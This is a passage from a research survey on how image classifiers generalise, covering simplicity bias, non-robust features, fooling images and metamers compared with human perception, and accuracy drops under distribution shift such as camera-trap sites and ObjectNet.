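Geirhos and colleagues tested networks trained on photographs, where nobody knows exactly how well each cue predicts the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built training sets with known relationships between cues and labels. In one set, every picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could sort the pictures by digit or by vehicle.

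Shah and colleagues trained four networks on pictures that each combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. All four reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced the digits in the test pictures at random, accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the photographs at random had no effect, although a network trained only on the photographs could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

The networks' logits also stayed essentially the same when the photographs changed. A zero above a truck, a combination that never appeared in training, therefore gets about the same confidence as a zero above a car. Confidence doesn't fall the way designers might expect it to on unfamiliar pictures, because the learned rule doesn't use the unfamiliar part.

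Shah and colleagues call one cue simpler than another if the boundary needed to separate the classes has fewer straight pieces. If one class lies to the left of zero on a line and the other to the right, a single cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts. The team built artificial data in which one number separated the classes with a single cut, while many others needed four. Each of these numbers predicted the label perfectly on its own. Networks used only the simple one, even when there were 249 complex ones. They were able to learn the complex ones, because they reached 100% accuracy again when the team removed the simple number.

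In another version, the simple number could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex one could still give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple number and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules, can therefore reduce accuracy even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Why training finds the simple cue first

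A small case shows how this can happen. Code the label $y$ as +1 or −1, and give a network two useful inputs among many that are pure noise. The simple input $x_1$ equals $y$. The complex input $x_2$ is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. Near the start of training, the push on each input's weights is roughly proportional to the average of $y$ times that input:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x_1] = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y\,x_2] = 0$$

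The second average is zero because the −1s and +1s cancel. Training therefore begins by strengthening the weights on $x_1$. Once the network classifies nearly everything correctly with $x_1$, the loss is low, so further training changes the weights on $x_2$ very little.

Shah and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With $d$ inputs and $k$ hidden units, after a fixed number of training steps, the weights on $x_1$ are close to $2/\sqrt{k}$ in size. The weights on $x_2$ stay close to their small starting values and are smaller than those on $x_1$ by a factor that grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$. The proof covers large $d$ and hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin.

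This bias is often an advantage. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes earlier findings that networks learn simple functions before complex ones. Researchers have often credited this tendency for networks' success on new data. The bias helps explain why Belrose and Pope's addition network learned to add. But the simplest rule may not be the intended one, as with the drawn smiles. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that misleading cues such as backgrounds are often the simple ones.

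Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that experimenters had relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a cue in an ordinary image. In photographs, a simple cue rarely predicts the label perfectly. The networks that Burgert and colleagues tested lost some accuracy whichever cue was missing, so they were using several. Complete dependence on one cue, as in the digit experiment, is probably an extreme case.

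Two common remedies did little in Shah and colleagues' tests. Combining separately trained networks still produced a classifier that did not use the complex cues, because every network had learned the simple one. Adversarial training made networks combine simple cues when there were several, but they still did not use the complex ones.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Anyone can see both the digit and the car in Shah and colleagues' pictures. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for cues that people cannot see. They use "feature" more broadly than for the numbers in a network's last layer, to mean any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

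$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees with the label after someone makes the worst small change $\delta$ allowed to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A feature that averages +0.5 on cats and −0.5 on dogs is useful for telling them apart, with $\rho = 0.5$. If an invisible change to a picture can move the feature by 2 in either direction, its worst-case average is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and it points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature useful but non-robust. The ordinary loss rewards a network for using it, just as it rewards using ears or tails.

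To test whether real images contain such features, they made a training set whose labels look wrong to people.

1. They trained a standard classifier on ordinary labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they picked a new target class, either at random or by a fixed rule such as "every dog becomes the next class on the list".
3. They changed the picture by a small amount until the classifier assigned it to the target class.
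4. They replaced the original label with the target class. A person looking at the result would see, for instance, a dog labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
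| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the stricter test because it consistently pairs what people see in the training pictures with the wrong class. A network that learned only the visible content would label ordinary dogs as the next class on the list and get almost everything wrong, so the trained network's correct answers must come from what it learned from the small changes.

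The search for those changes used only the first classifier, yet a new network learned from them to recognise many real cats. So at least some of the changes, like the pixel subsets that Carter and colleagues selected, must reflect patterns in real pictures and not just accidents of one network's weights.

In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from unrelated pictures and altered each one until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same last-layer features as a chosen training picture. The new pictures mostly contained cues that this network used. A classifier trained on them with the usual loss and procedure had some resistance to attack. The researchers conclude that vulnerability to adversarial examples depends partly on the data, and that making classifiers use only human-like cues will require building human preferences into training.

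### Criticism of the mislabelled-picture experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces several comments, with replies, published in the online journal *Distill*. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the small changes might also contain faint traces of visible cues. When the new labels are random, a picture's original content is unrelated to its label, so even a faint visible trace of the new class could be informative.

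Goh built ten provably robust features, trained a linear classifier on them using the randomly relabelled pictures, and got 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test. Some of the original result therefore came from visible cues. The 23.5% is a minimum, since a more powerful classifier might extract more from robust cues. The total for CIFAR-10 in Ilyas and colleagues' table is 63.3%, but Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. On the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule, the same method got 6.81%, below the 10% expected from guessing, and Goh accepts the original result for those pictures as sound. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed rule to keep robust cues from contributing in this way.

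Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. The method looks for a small change that fools one network $f$ into answering the target class $t$ while ten other networks $f_i$ still give the correct label $y$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathcal{L}(f_i, x, y)$$

The resulting changes fooled the chosen network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment on CIFAR-10, limiting either the change to each pixel or the overall size of the change. The new network's accuracy on correct labels measures what it learned from the invisible patterns, while its accuracy on shifted labels, where every dog counts as the next class, measures what it learned from the visible content.

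| Training pictures | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard changes, per-pixel limit | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's changes, per-pixel limit | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard changes, overall limit | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's changes, overall limit | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's changes, the new networks learned the visible content and almost nothing that helped with the correct labels. In a separate example with no hidden pattern in the data, Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. There is a rule for this task that withstands very large changes to the images, but the network memorised the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image.

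Ilyas and colleagues answer that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that fixing the accidental kind will not remove these. They add that changes without a learnable pattern also fail to fool other networks, which fits their view that attacks transfer because networks learn the same non-robust features. Both replies are reasonable. They also say that networks trained under the fixed rule learn the invisible association better than the visible one. Nakkiran's figures support this for changes with an overall limit but not for those with a per-pixel limit, so which cue dominates seems to depend on how one makes the changes.

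Nakkiran also objects to the definition, arguing that it would apply to any dataset, because for any robust feature someone could construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on every image in the data. This objection doesn't affect the experiment with a fixed rule, which measures accuracy on real pictures and doesn't rely on the definition. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) infers from this work that the features behind networks' sensitivity to adversarial examples are more than noise in a training set. That is true of the changes that Ilyas and colleagues used, but not of Nakkiran's.

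### Learning more than one rule from the same labels

If the labels fit several rules, engineers can train a network to learn more than one and choose between them later. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose a method for doing this, called DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. In their example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, so the labels fit both a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule the designers intended.

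DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must fit the labelled pictures. The method also uses unlabelled pictures from the setting where the classifier will work, and penalises heads whose answers on them are statistically related. The penalty for two heads with answers $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ is their mutual information:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) \,\big\|\, p(\hat{y}_1)\,p(\hat{y}_2)\big)$$

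Suppose the unlabelled pictures show cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand. If both heads classify by the ground and always agree, the penalty is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If both use the ground but give opposite answers, the penalty is the same. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the ground, one answer doesn't help predict the other, and the penalty is zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would have favoured the pair that gives opposite answers.

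A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets most of them right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels. On pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a vehicle, one label was enough to pick the better head. DivDis scored over 75% on these pictures, while existing methods did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

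They also tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds, after removing every training picture in which the background did not match the bird. They measured accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8% together, and using extra labels to choose the better one, as DivDis does, raised this only to 36.0%. Extra labels don't help much if both networks have learned the background. On tumour images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled pictures, DivDis scored 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled pictures.

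DivDis had an advantage in some of these comparisons, because several of the older methods had no access to the unlabelled pictures, and Lee and colleagues expected those methods to fail. On a set of celebrity faces, however, DivDis scored 55.0% on the worst group, while one older method reached 81.1% when its engineers could tune it using labels for each group.

The method depends on unlabelled pictures in which the cues occur separately. If all the cows in these pictures stand on grass too, the penalty cannot separate a rule based on the animal from one based on the ground. With only two heads, the second may also learn some other unintended cue instead of the intended concept. A small set of labels will identify the better of the two rules, but both may be unintended.

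### Concept extrapolation

Aligned AI, a company in Oxford, has worked on a similar idea called concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept learned from a narrow set of examples to new situations. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI discusses the idea in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), which also covers whether a concept has only one correct extension and whether the approach is possible.

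*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test that uses HappyFaces, a collection of images that each show a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images the face and the word always agree, so the labels could refer to either emotion or text. The right answer for a smiling face marked "SAD" therefore depends on which task was meant. A successful program should produce one classifier for emotion and one for text, then ask a person about the images on which they differ. Lee and colleagues' version of Waterbirds is similar, because background and bird also agree perfectly in training.

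In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the company's method to the tank detector story that Hibbard had complained of. They trained a CLIP image classifier on pictures of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly, but on new pictures without the same bias it confused bright scenes with tanks. The company reports that its algorithm found a second rule that fitted the labels and also classified the new pictures correctly. It says the two pictures on which the rules disagreed most made it obvious which rule was about tanks.

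The demonstration with the ordinary classifier makes the old story plausible. The claims for the new algorithm are harder to assess, because the post shows rows of 30 example pictures but gives no accuracy figures and doesn't explain how the algorithm works. A reader who asked for technical details was referred to earlier essays and a forthcoming paper. Nobody could reproduce the result from the post alone, whereas Lee and colleagues released the code for DivDis.

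In a press release, Aligned AI also claimed to be the first to surpass a benchmark called CoinRun, by teaching an AI "to 'think' in human-like concepts". CoinRun is a video game, so even if the claim were independently confirmed, it would apply to an agent that plays the game, not to an image classifier.

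## Comparisons between human and classifier judgements of strange images

When a classifier labels a patch of static "robin", the answer looks meaningless to a person. It could be random, if it depends on accidents of one network's training and another network trained the same way would answer differently. It could be systematic but unhelpful, if many networks give the same answer because of a pattern that carries no information about real robins. Or it could be systematic and predictive, if the pattern is more common in photographs of robins but people cannot see it.

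People can't tell which of these is true just by looking at the image. A person would see ordinary mislabelled pictures in both Ilyas and colleagues' altered set and Nakkiran's, but only the first set taught new networks much about recognising real cats. Experimenters can show an image to other networks, check whether the pattern helps with real photographs, and ask people what they see, which is sometimes more than the experimenters expected.

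### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess which answer it had given. They recruited a separate group of 200 people online for each of the eight experiments, except one, which had 400.

The first experiment used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to get confident labels from AlexNet. Participants saw each image with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they picked it more than half the time for 45 of the 48 images.

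Colour alone might be enough to choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob, so Zhou and Firestone made the task harder. In one version, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel", and people still tended to pick its first choice for 71% of the images. In another, participants chose from all 48 labels. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. The results were almost the same for another group, who saw the same 48 labels but were just asked "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

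For the static images, participants saw eight at a time, with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the image that best fitted the label. They matched every image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. Participants also agreed with the classifier more often than chance in all the remaining experiments, which used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures.

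Zhou and Firestone did not test images with slight changes to every pixel, and they doubt that anyone could decipher such changes. They also think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the objects. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. A classifier that must pick from a fixed list cannot express that difference, and the participants could not express it either.

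### How strong the agreement is

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed these data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and found much weaker agreement than the headline figures suggest. Zhou and Firestone had mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By this standard, about 45% of participants would count as agreeing even if they all guessed at random. The table compares the share of participants who agreed by this standard with the average share of images on which a participant chose the machine's label.

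| Images and choice offered | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
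| Photographs with a noisy corner | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When people chose from 48 labels, they matched the classifier's choice on about five of 48 images. This is nearly five times the chance rate, so the agreement is real, but none of the 335 participants matched it on half of the images or more. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

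Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using broad features such as colour and curvature to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they took ten of the images and offered four labels for each, so chance agreement with the machine was 25%. People chose the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the three alternatives were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the researchers picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. For example, one image contained a glowing orange curve that AlexNet called a volcano, and the alternatives they picked were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

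The researchers chose these alternatives because they seemed to fit the image, so low agreement was likely. Still, people do not see the orange curve as specifically a volcano, whereas the network gave that label more than 99% confidence with all 1,000 classes available. But the evolutionary search had selected the image for that high confidence, and nobody had run a similar search for images that make people choose "volcano".

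Agreement also depended on which fooling image represented a class. A separate group picked the most and least convincing of five images for each of ten classes. New participants agreed with the network well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing, although the network was equally confident in both. On fooling images evolved for a digit classifier, agreement was close to chance, and on the digit images made of static it was indistinguishable from chance.

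Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static images, using gradients to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18. Participants asked which of three images matched a class did no better than guessing, and no single image was chosen correctly significantly more often than chance. This need not conflict with Zhou and Firestone's result for static, because different static images may produce different results. Zhou and Firestone's eight images came from an evolutionary search, and some had a faint object near the centre.

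In a final experiment, the team used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. People still chose the networks' label less often than chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. In that condition, two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The networks' answers to these images therefore can't be random results of one network's training. They may be systematic but unhelpful, or systematic and predictive. The experiment doesn't show which, because it didn't test the patterns on real photographs.

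### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Fooling images show that a network can give the same label to a pattern and a photograph. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for images that also produce the same internal activations as a photograph. They call such an image a model metamer, after the term for different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart.

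Metamers arise when a network discards the difference between two inputs. For example, if one stage passes on only the sum of two pixel values, the inputs (3, 5) and (7, 1) both become 8, and no later stage can recover the difference. The network is invariant to that change, meaning the change doesn't affect later stages. Some invariance is necessary, since a classifier should label a cat the same way whether the light comes from the left or the right. People have invariances too, which may or may not match the network's.

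To make a metamer for a natural image $x$, Feather and colleagues recorded the numbers $h_\ell(x)$ that the network computed at stage $\ell$. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to find

$$x' = \arg\min_{x'} \lVert h_\ell(x') - h_\ell(x) \rVert$$

apart from a normalising factor. They accepted the result only if the match was far closer than for random pairs of natural images and the network gave $x'$ the same label as $x$. Because the numbers at stage $\ell$ nearly match, so do those at every later stage.

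Groups of about 20 people then saw the metamers briefly and sorted them into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of ten networks trained on labelled images closely resembled the original pictures, and people recognised them. People did worse on metamers from later stages and were close to chance on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still recognised these as well as the originals. The team found the same pattern in networks trained without labels and in networks that recognise spoken words.

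Adversarial examples show that a network can be sensitive to changes that people ignore. Metamers show that it can also be insensitive to changes that make an object unrecognisable to people. The same network can have both problems, and fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant to adversarial attack. One of them smooths away fine detail before each step that lowers the resolution of its internal representation, so that the detail doesn't turn into false patterns. Its metamers were much more recognisable than the other's.

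Training on pictures repainted to weaken texture did not make metamers more recognisable, so the mismatch is not just texture bias. Adversarial training, which fits a network to images altered in the worst-case way, did make them more recognisable, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, metamers from the late stages were harder to recognise than natural images.

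Other networks usually failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across all networks and stages, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly ones that people also recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of the invariances are specific to a single network. To that extent, the label on a noisy metamer is random in the sense used above, unlike the labels that ten networks shared in Dujmović and colleagues' experiment.

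As with fooling images, the search doesn't show how often such an invariance matters for ordinary photographs. Researchers can't make metamers for an individual person in the same way, because they would need access to the brain's internal responses, so people might have peculiar invariances of their own. Feather and colleagues think such invariances are unlikely to explain the whole mismatch, since changes to training and design removed part of it. They acknowledge that passing the test would prove little, because a program that copied its input unchanged would pass.

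### Changes that affect people as well

In the experiments described so far, people judged images made to suit an ordinary classifier. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* whether an adversarially trained network could find changes to a photograph that also alter what people report seeing.

They measured the size of a change by squaring the change to each colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. For images of 224 by 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, the largest possible distance is about 388, and two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. The study concentrated on changes of up to 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image would move every value by about 20 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a change can be small compared with the difference between two photographs and still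 be visible.

Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without the original for comparison, and chose one of nine animal categories. The team estimated that random changes of up to 30 in size leave people's judgements of objects stable. Changes of the same size computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 also had very little effect on people. But when the team computed the changes on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

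The changes could also steer people towards a chosen category. At a size of 30, participants picked the target about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target class, up to the same size, had no measurable effect. The method worked about as well when the starting picture was an unrelated photograph from the internet (55%). Gaziv and colleagues report that the disruption hardly depended on viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing alone doesn't explain it.

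The controls make it hard to explain these results by the amount of change alone. The direction of the change matters too, and adversarial training produces directions that contain something people can see. This fits the earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that maximising such a network's confidence produces images of recognisable animals. The visible content also limits what the results show about human vision. If the change adds cat-like features to a dog, a viewer who answers "cat" may be describing the picture correctly. Calling that answer an error assumes that the original label still applies.

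People still needed changes about twice as large as a second copy of the network did to be disrupted by the same amount. Gaziv and colleagues tested one network design and don't claim that it finds every change people are sensitive to.

Fainter changes affect people less. In an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), described by Dujmović and colleagues, people saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds. Adversarial changes lowered their accuracy by less than 10%, while networks confidently gave the wrong label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also report that subtle changes made to mislead networks influence people.

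### Noise, real pattern or artefact

Classifiers use patterns that people don't see, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least some of these patterns predict the labels of real pictures. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that a predictive pattern may still be an artefact, meaning a regular, repeatable effect of the way an instrument interacts with the world.

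One of Buckner's examples is the Doppler effect, which makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes, although the horn keeps making the same sound. Listeners who don't know the cause will draw a false conclusion about the horn, but forecasters who understand the effect can use it to estimate how fast a storm is moving. An artefact can therefore mislead or inform, depending on what its users want to measure and whether they understand where it came from.

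Buckner also warns against assuming that a pattern is an artefact because people can't see it. Some animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that people miss. On this view, an unexpected label is not necessarily an error, and its predictive value does not necessarily make it an insight. Researchers need to find out which designs and training methods produce a pattern before they decide whether to rely on it.

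Buckner suggests training different kinds of network on the same data to see whether the same pattern appears. This would identify many effects that are specific to one design, but agreement between networks is weaker evidence when they have a lot in common. The ten networks in the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues all learned from ImageNet, and most were convolutional networks with related designs, so they could share an artefact.

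Even a real, well-understood pattern may be a shortcut, as grass is in Lee and colleagues' example of cows and camels. Buckner's question of whether a pattern is real is therefore separate from the question of whether it belongs to the intended concept.

### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

Recent comparisons between people and models mostly use distorted photographs instead of fooling images, and they count whether both get the same images wrong. The usual measure is error consistency, written as the Greek letter kappa:

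$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the two are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80, $\kappa$ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images.

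*LAION-C* (2025) found agreement scores of 0.15 to 0.45 between networks and people on a set of heavily altered images made to challenge recent models. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 0.28 for a large CLIP model on 17 other sets of altered images. Blurring the images before giving them to the model raised its score to 0.37, above the previous best of 0.31. This closed about half of the remaining gap to the agreement between people.

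Blurring probably helps because the human eye and the early stages of visual processing also remove fine detail, particularly when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. Some of the mismatch between people and networks may therefore come from detail that people had no chance to use. Zhou and Firestone had suggested a similar explanation for why people can't decipher the faintest adversarial changes. This explanation can't cover every case because, as Dujmović and colleagues point out, some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

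The maximum possible error consistency also depends on accuracy. If a network is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, $\kappa$ cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the person also fails on every image the network gets wrong. Wolff and colleagues show that this creates a trade-off, since a model that becomes more accurate than people on distorted pictures has to become less like them on this measure. A low score can therefore mean that the network makes different mistakes from people or that it makes fewer of them.

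Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how much they lowered people's accuracy. Two people generally made errors on the same images more often than a person and a network did. Vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. For moderate distortions, several models also chose the same wrong label as people nearly as often as people did with each other, which is better evidence of shared cues than failing on the same image.

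With the most extreme distortions, people could only guess, and they agreed much less in their errors. Xu and colleagues argue that agreement among people should be the baseline for judging models. The same reasoning applies to fooling images. If people give scattered answers to a patch of static, a network has no common human answer to match, and we can learn little about it from its low agreement with any one person.

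Results are mixed on tasks other than naming a single object. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that recent multimodal models, which handle both images and text, made fewer errors of every type than older systems when describing scenes. The one type of error that remained significant suggests that these models sometimes base a description on different parts of the image than people do. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025), models took six chart-reading tests. Their pattern of errors across questions resembled the human pattern much less than the patterns of two random halves of the human participants resembled each other. The models tested included GPT-4V, which newer systems have since replaced.

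## Tests on familiar objects in unfamiliar images

Under covariate shift, each image still has a correct label, so researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy. In 2018 and 2019, four teams tested classifiers on ordinary animals and objects shown in new places, in odd positions or in unusually difficult photographs. Accuracy fell sharply in all four tests. Later models trained on captioned images from the web do much better on such tests, but it is hard to tell whether they generalise better or were trained on similar pictures.

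### Animals at new camera sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when heat or motion triggers them. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 such pictures of 15 kinds of animal, taken at 20 sites in the American Southwest. They took an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on pictures from ten of the sites. They then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

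| Input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Whole photographs, using the most confident answer in a burst of frames | 17.7% | 34.5% |
| Photograph cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Cropped photographs, using the most confident answer in a burst | 7.1% | 15.8% |

A camera trap photographs the same scene every time, so a network can learn to associate a species with a particular bush or rock. Cropping out most of the scene reduced the gap in error rate between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, so the background probably accounts for part of the gap. But even with cropped pictures, the error rate was more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones. Cropped pictures from different sites also differ in lighting, angle and type of flash. The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new sites, so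 it probably doesn't explain the gap.

Training on more pictures from the same sites hardly improved accuracy on new sites. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures from each site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

The evidence about confidence is limited to a few examples. At new sites, the network labelled one bobcat "cat" in three frames with an average confidence of 82%, and another bobcat "raccoon" with 84%. Beery and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how often confident mistakes occurred.

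Researchers still use these pictures. *WildIng* (2026), a method for recognising animals in new regions, uses them with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna. The two sets differ in landscape as well as camera.

### Objects in odd poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only an object's position and the lighting. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found on or near roads, such as school buses and traffic lights, on a plain background. Inception-v3 could recognise these computer-generated objects in ordinary poses, labelling 83.2% of the renderings correctly with an average confidence of 78%.

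The team then rotated each object at random and moved it within the camera's view. The network classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of poses. Turning an object about 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly classified pose was sometimes enough to produce a wrong answer.

In this experiment, confidence tended to fall along with accuracy. The typical confidence was 41% for correct answers and 21% for wrong ones. But wrong answers with at least 70% confidence occurred throughout the range of poses and included 797 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. A user who ignored low-confidence answers would avoid many of the mistakes, but not all.

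The 3.09% figure does not estimate accuracy on the road. Random rotation made an upside-down bus as likely as an upright one, and many of the random positions were far from the camera, where objects look small. Correct answers were concentrated at closer range.

Alcorn and colleagues also report that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. Most of this overlap would be expected by chance if those networks also fail on about 97% of random poses.

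Adding misclassified poses of 30 objects to the training set did not help the network much with other 3D models of the same classes, so it had not learned, for example, how buses in general look from below.

### Household objects photographed to order

People who post photographs online usually show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where chairs belong. To avoid these patterns, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each person one of four rooms, one of 50 rotations for the object and one of three camera viewpoints. After checking the pictures, the team kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

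On those 113 classes, six ImageNet networks released between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. One of them, ResNet-152, was right 29% of the time. Its accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms for a given class, 20 points between rotations and 15 points between viewpoints. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the more favourable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level, which is good evidence that the network depended on typical settings and poses. They measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks' confidence also fell.

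People scored around 95%, but this comparison favours them somewhat. Seven people said which objects were present in a scene, whereas a classifier has to pick out the one object the photographer had in mind. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) similarly points out that ObjectNet photographs often contain several objects, while most ImageNet photographs contain one, so part of the drop may come from clutter. It proposes drawing a box around the intended object and giving the classifier only that part. Barbu and colleagues describe many of their backgrounds as uncluttered, but the camera-trap results suggest that cropping can make a large difference.

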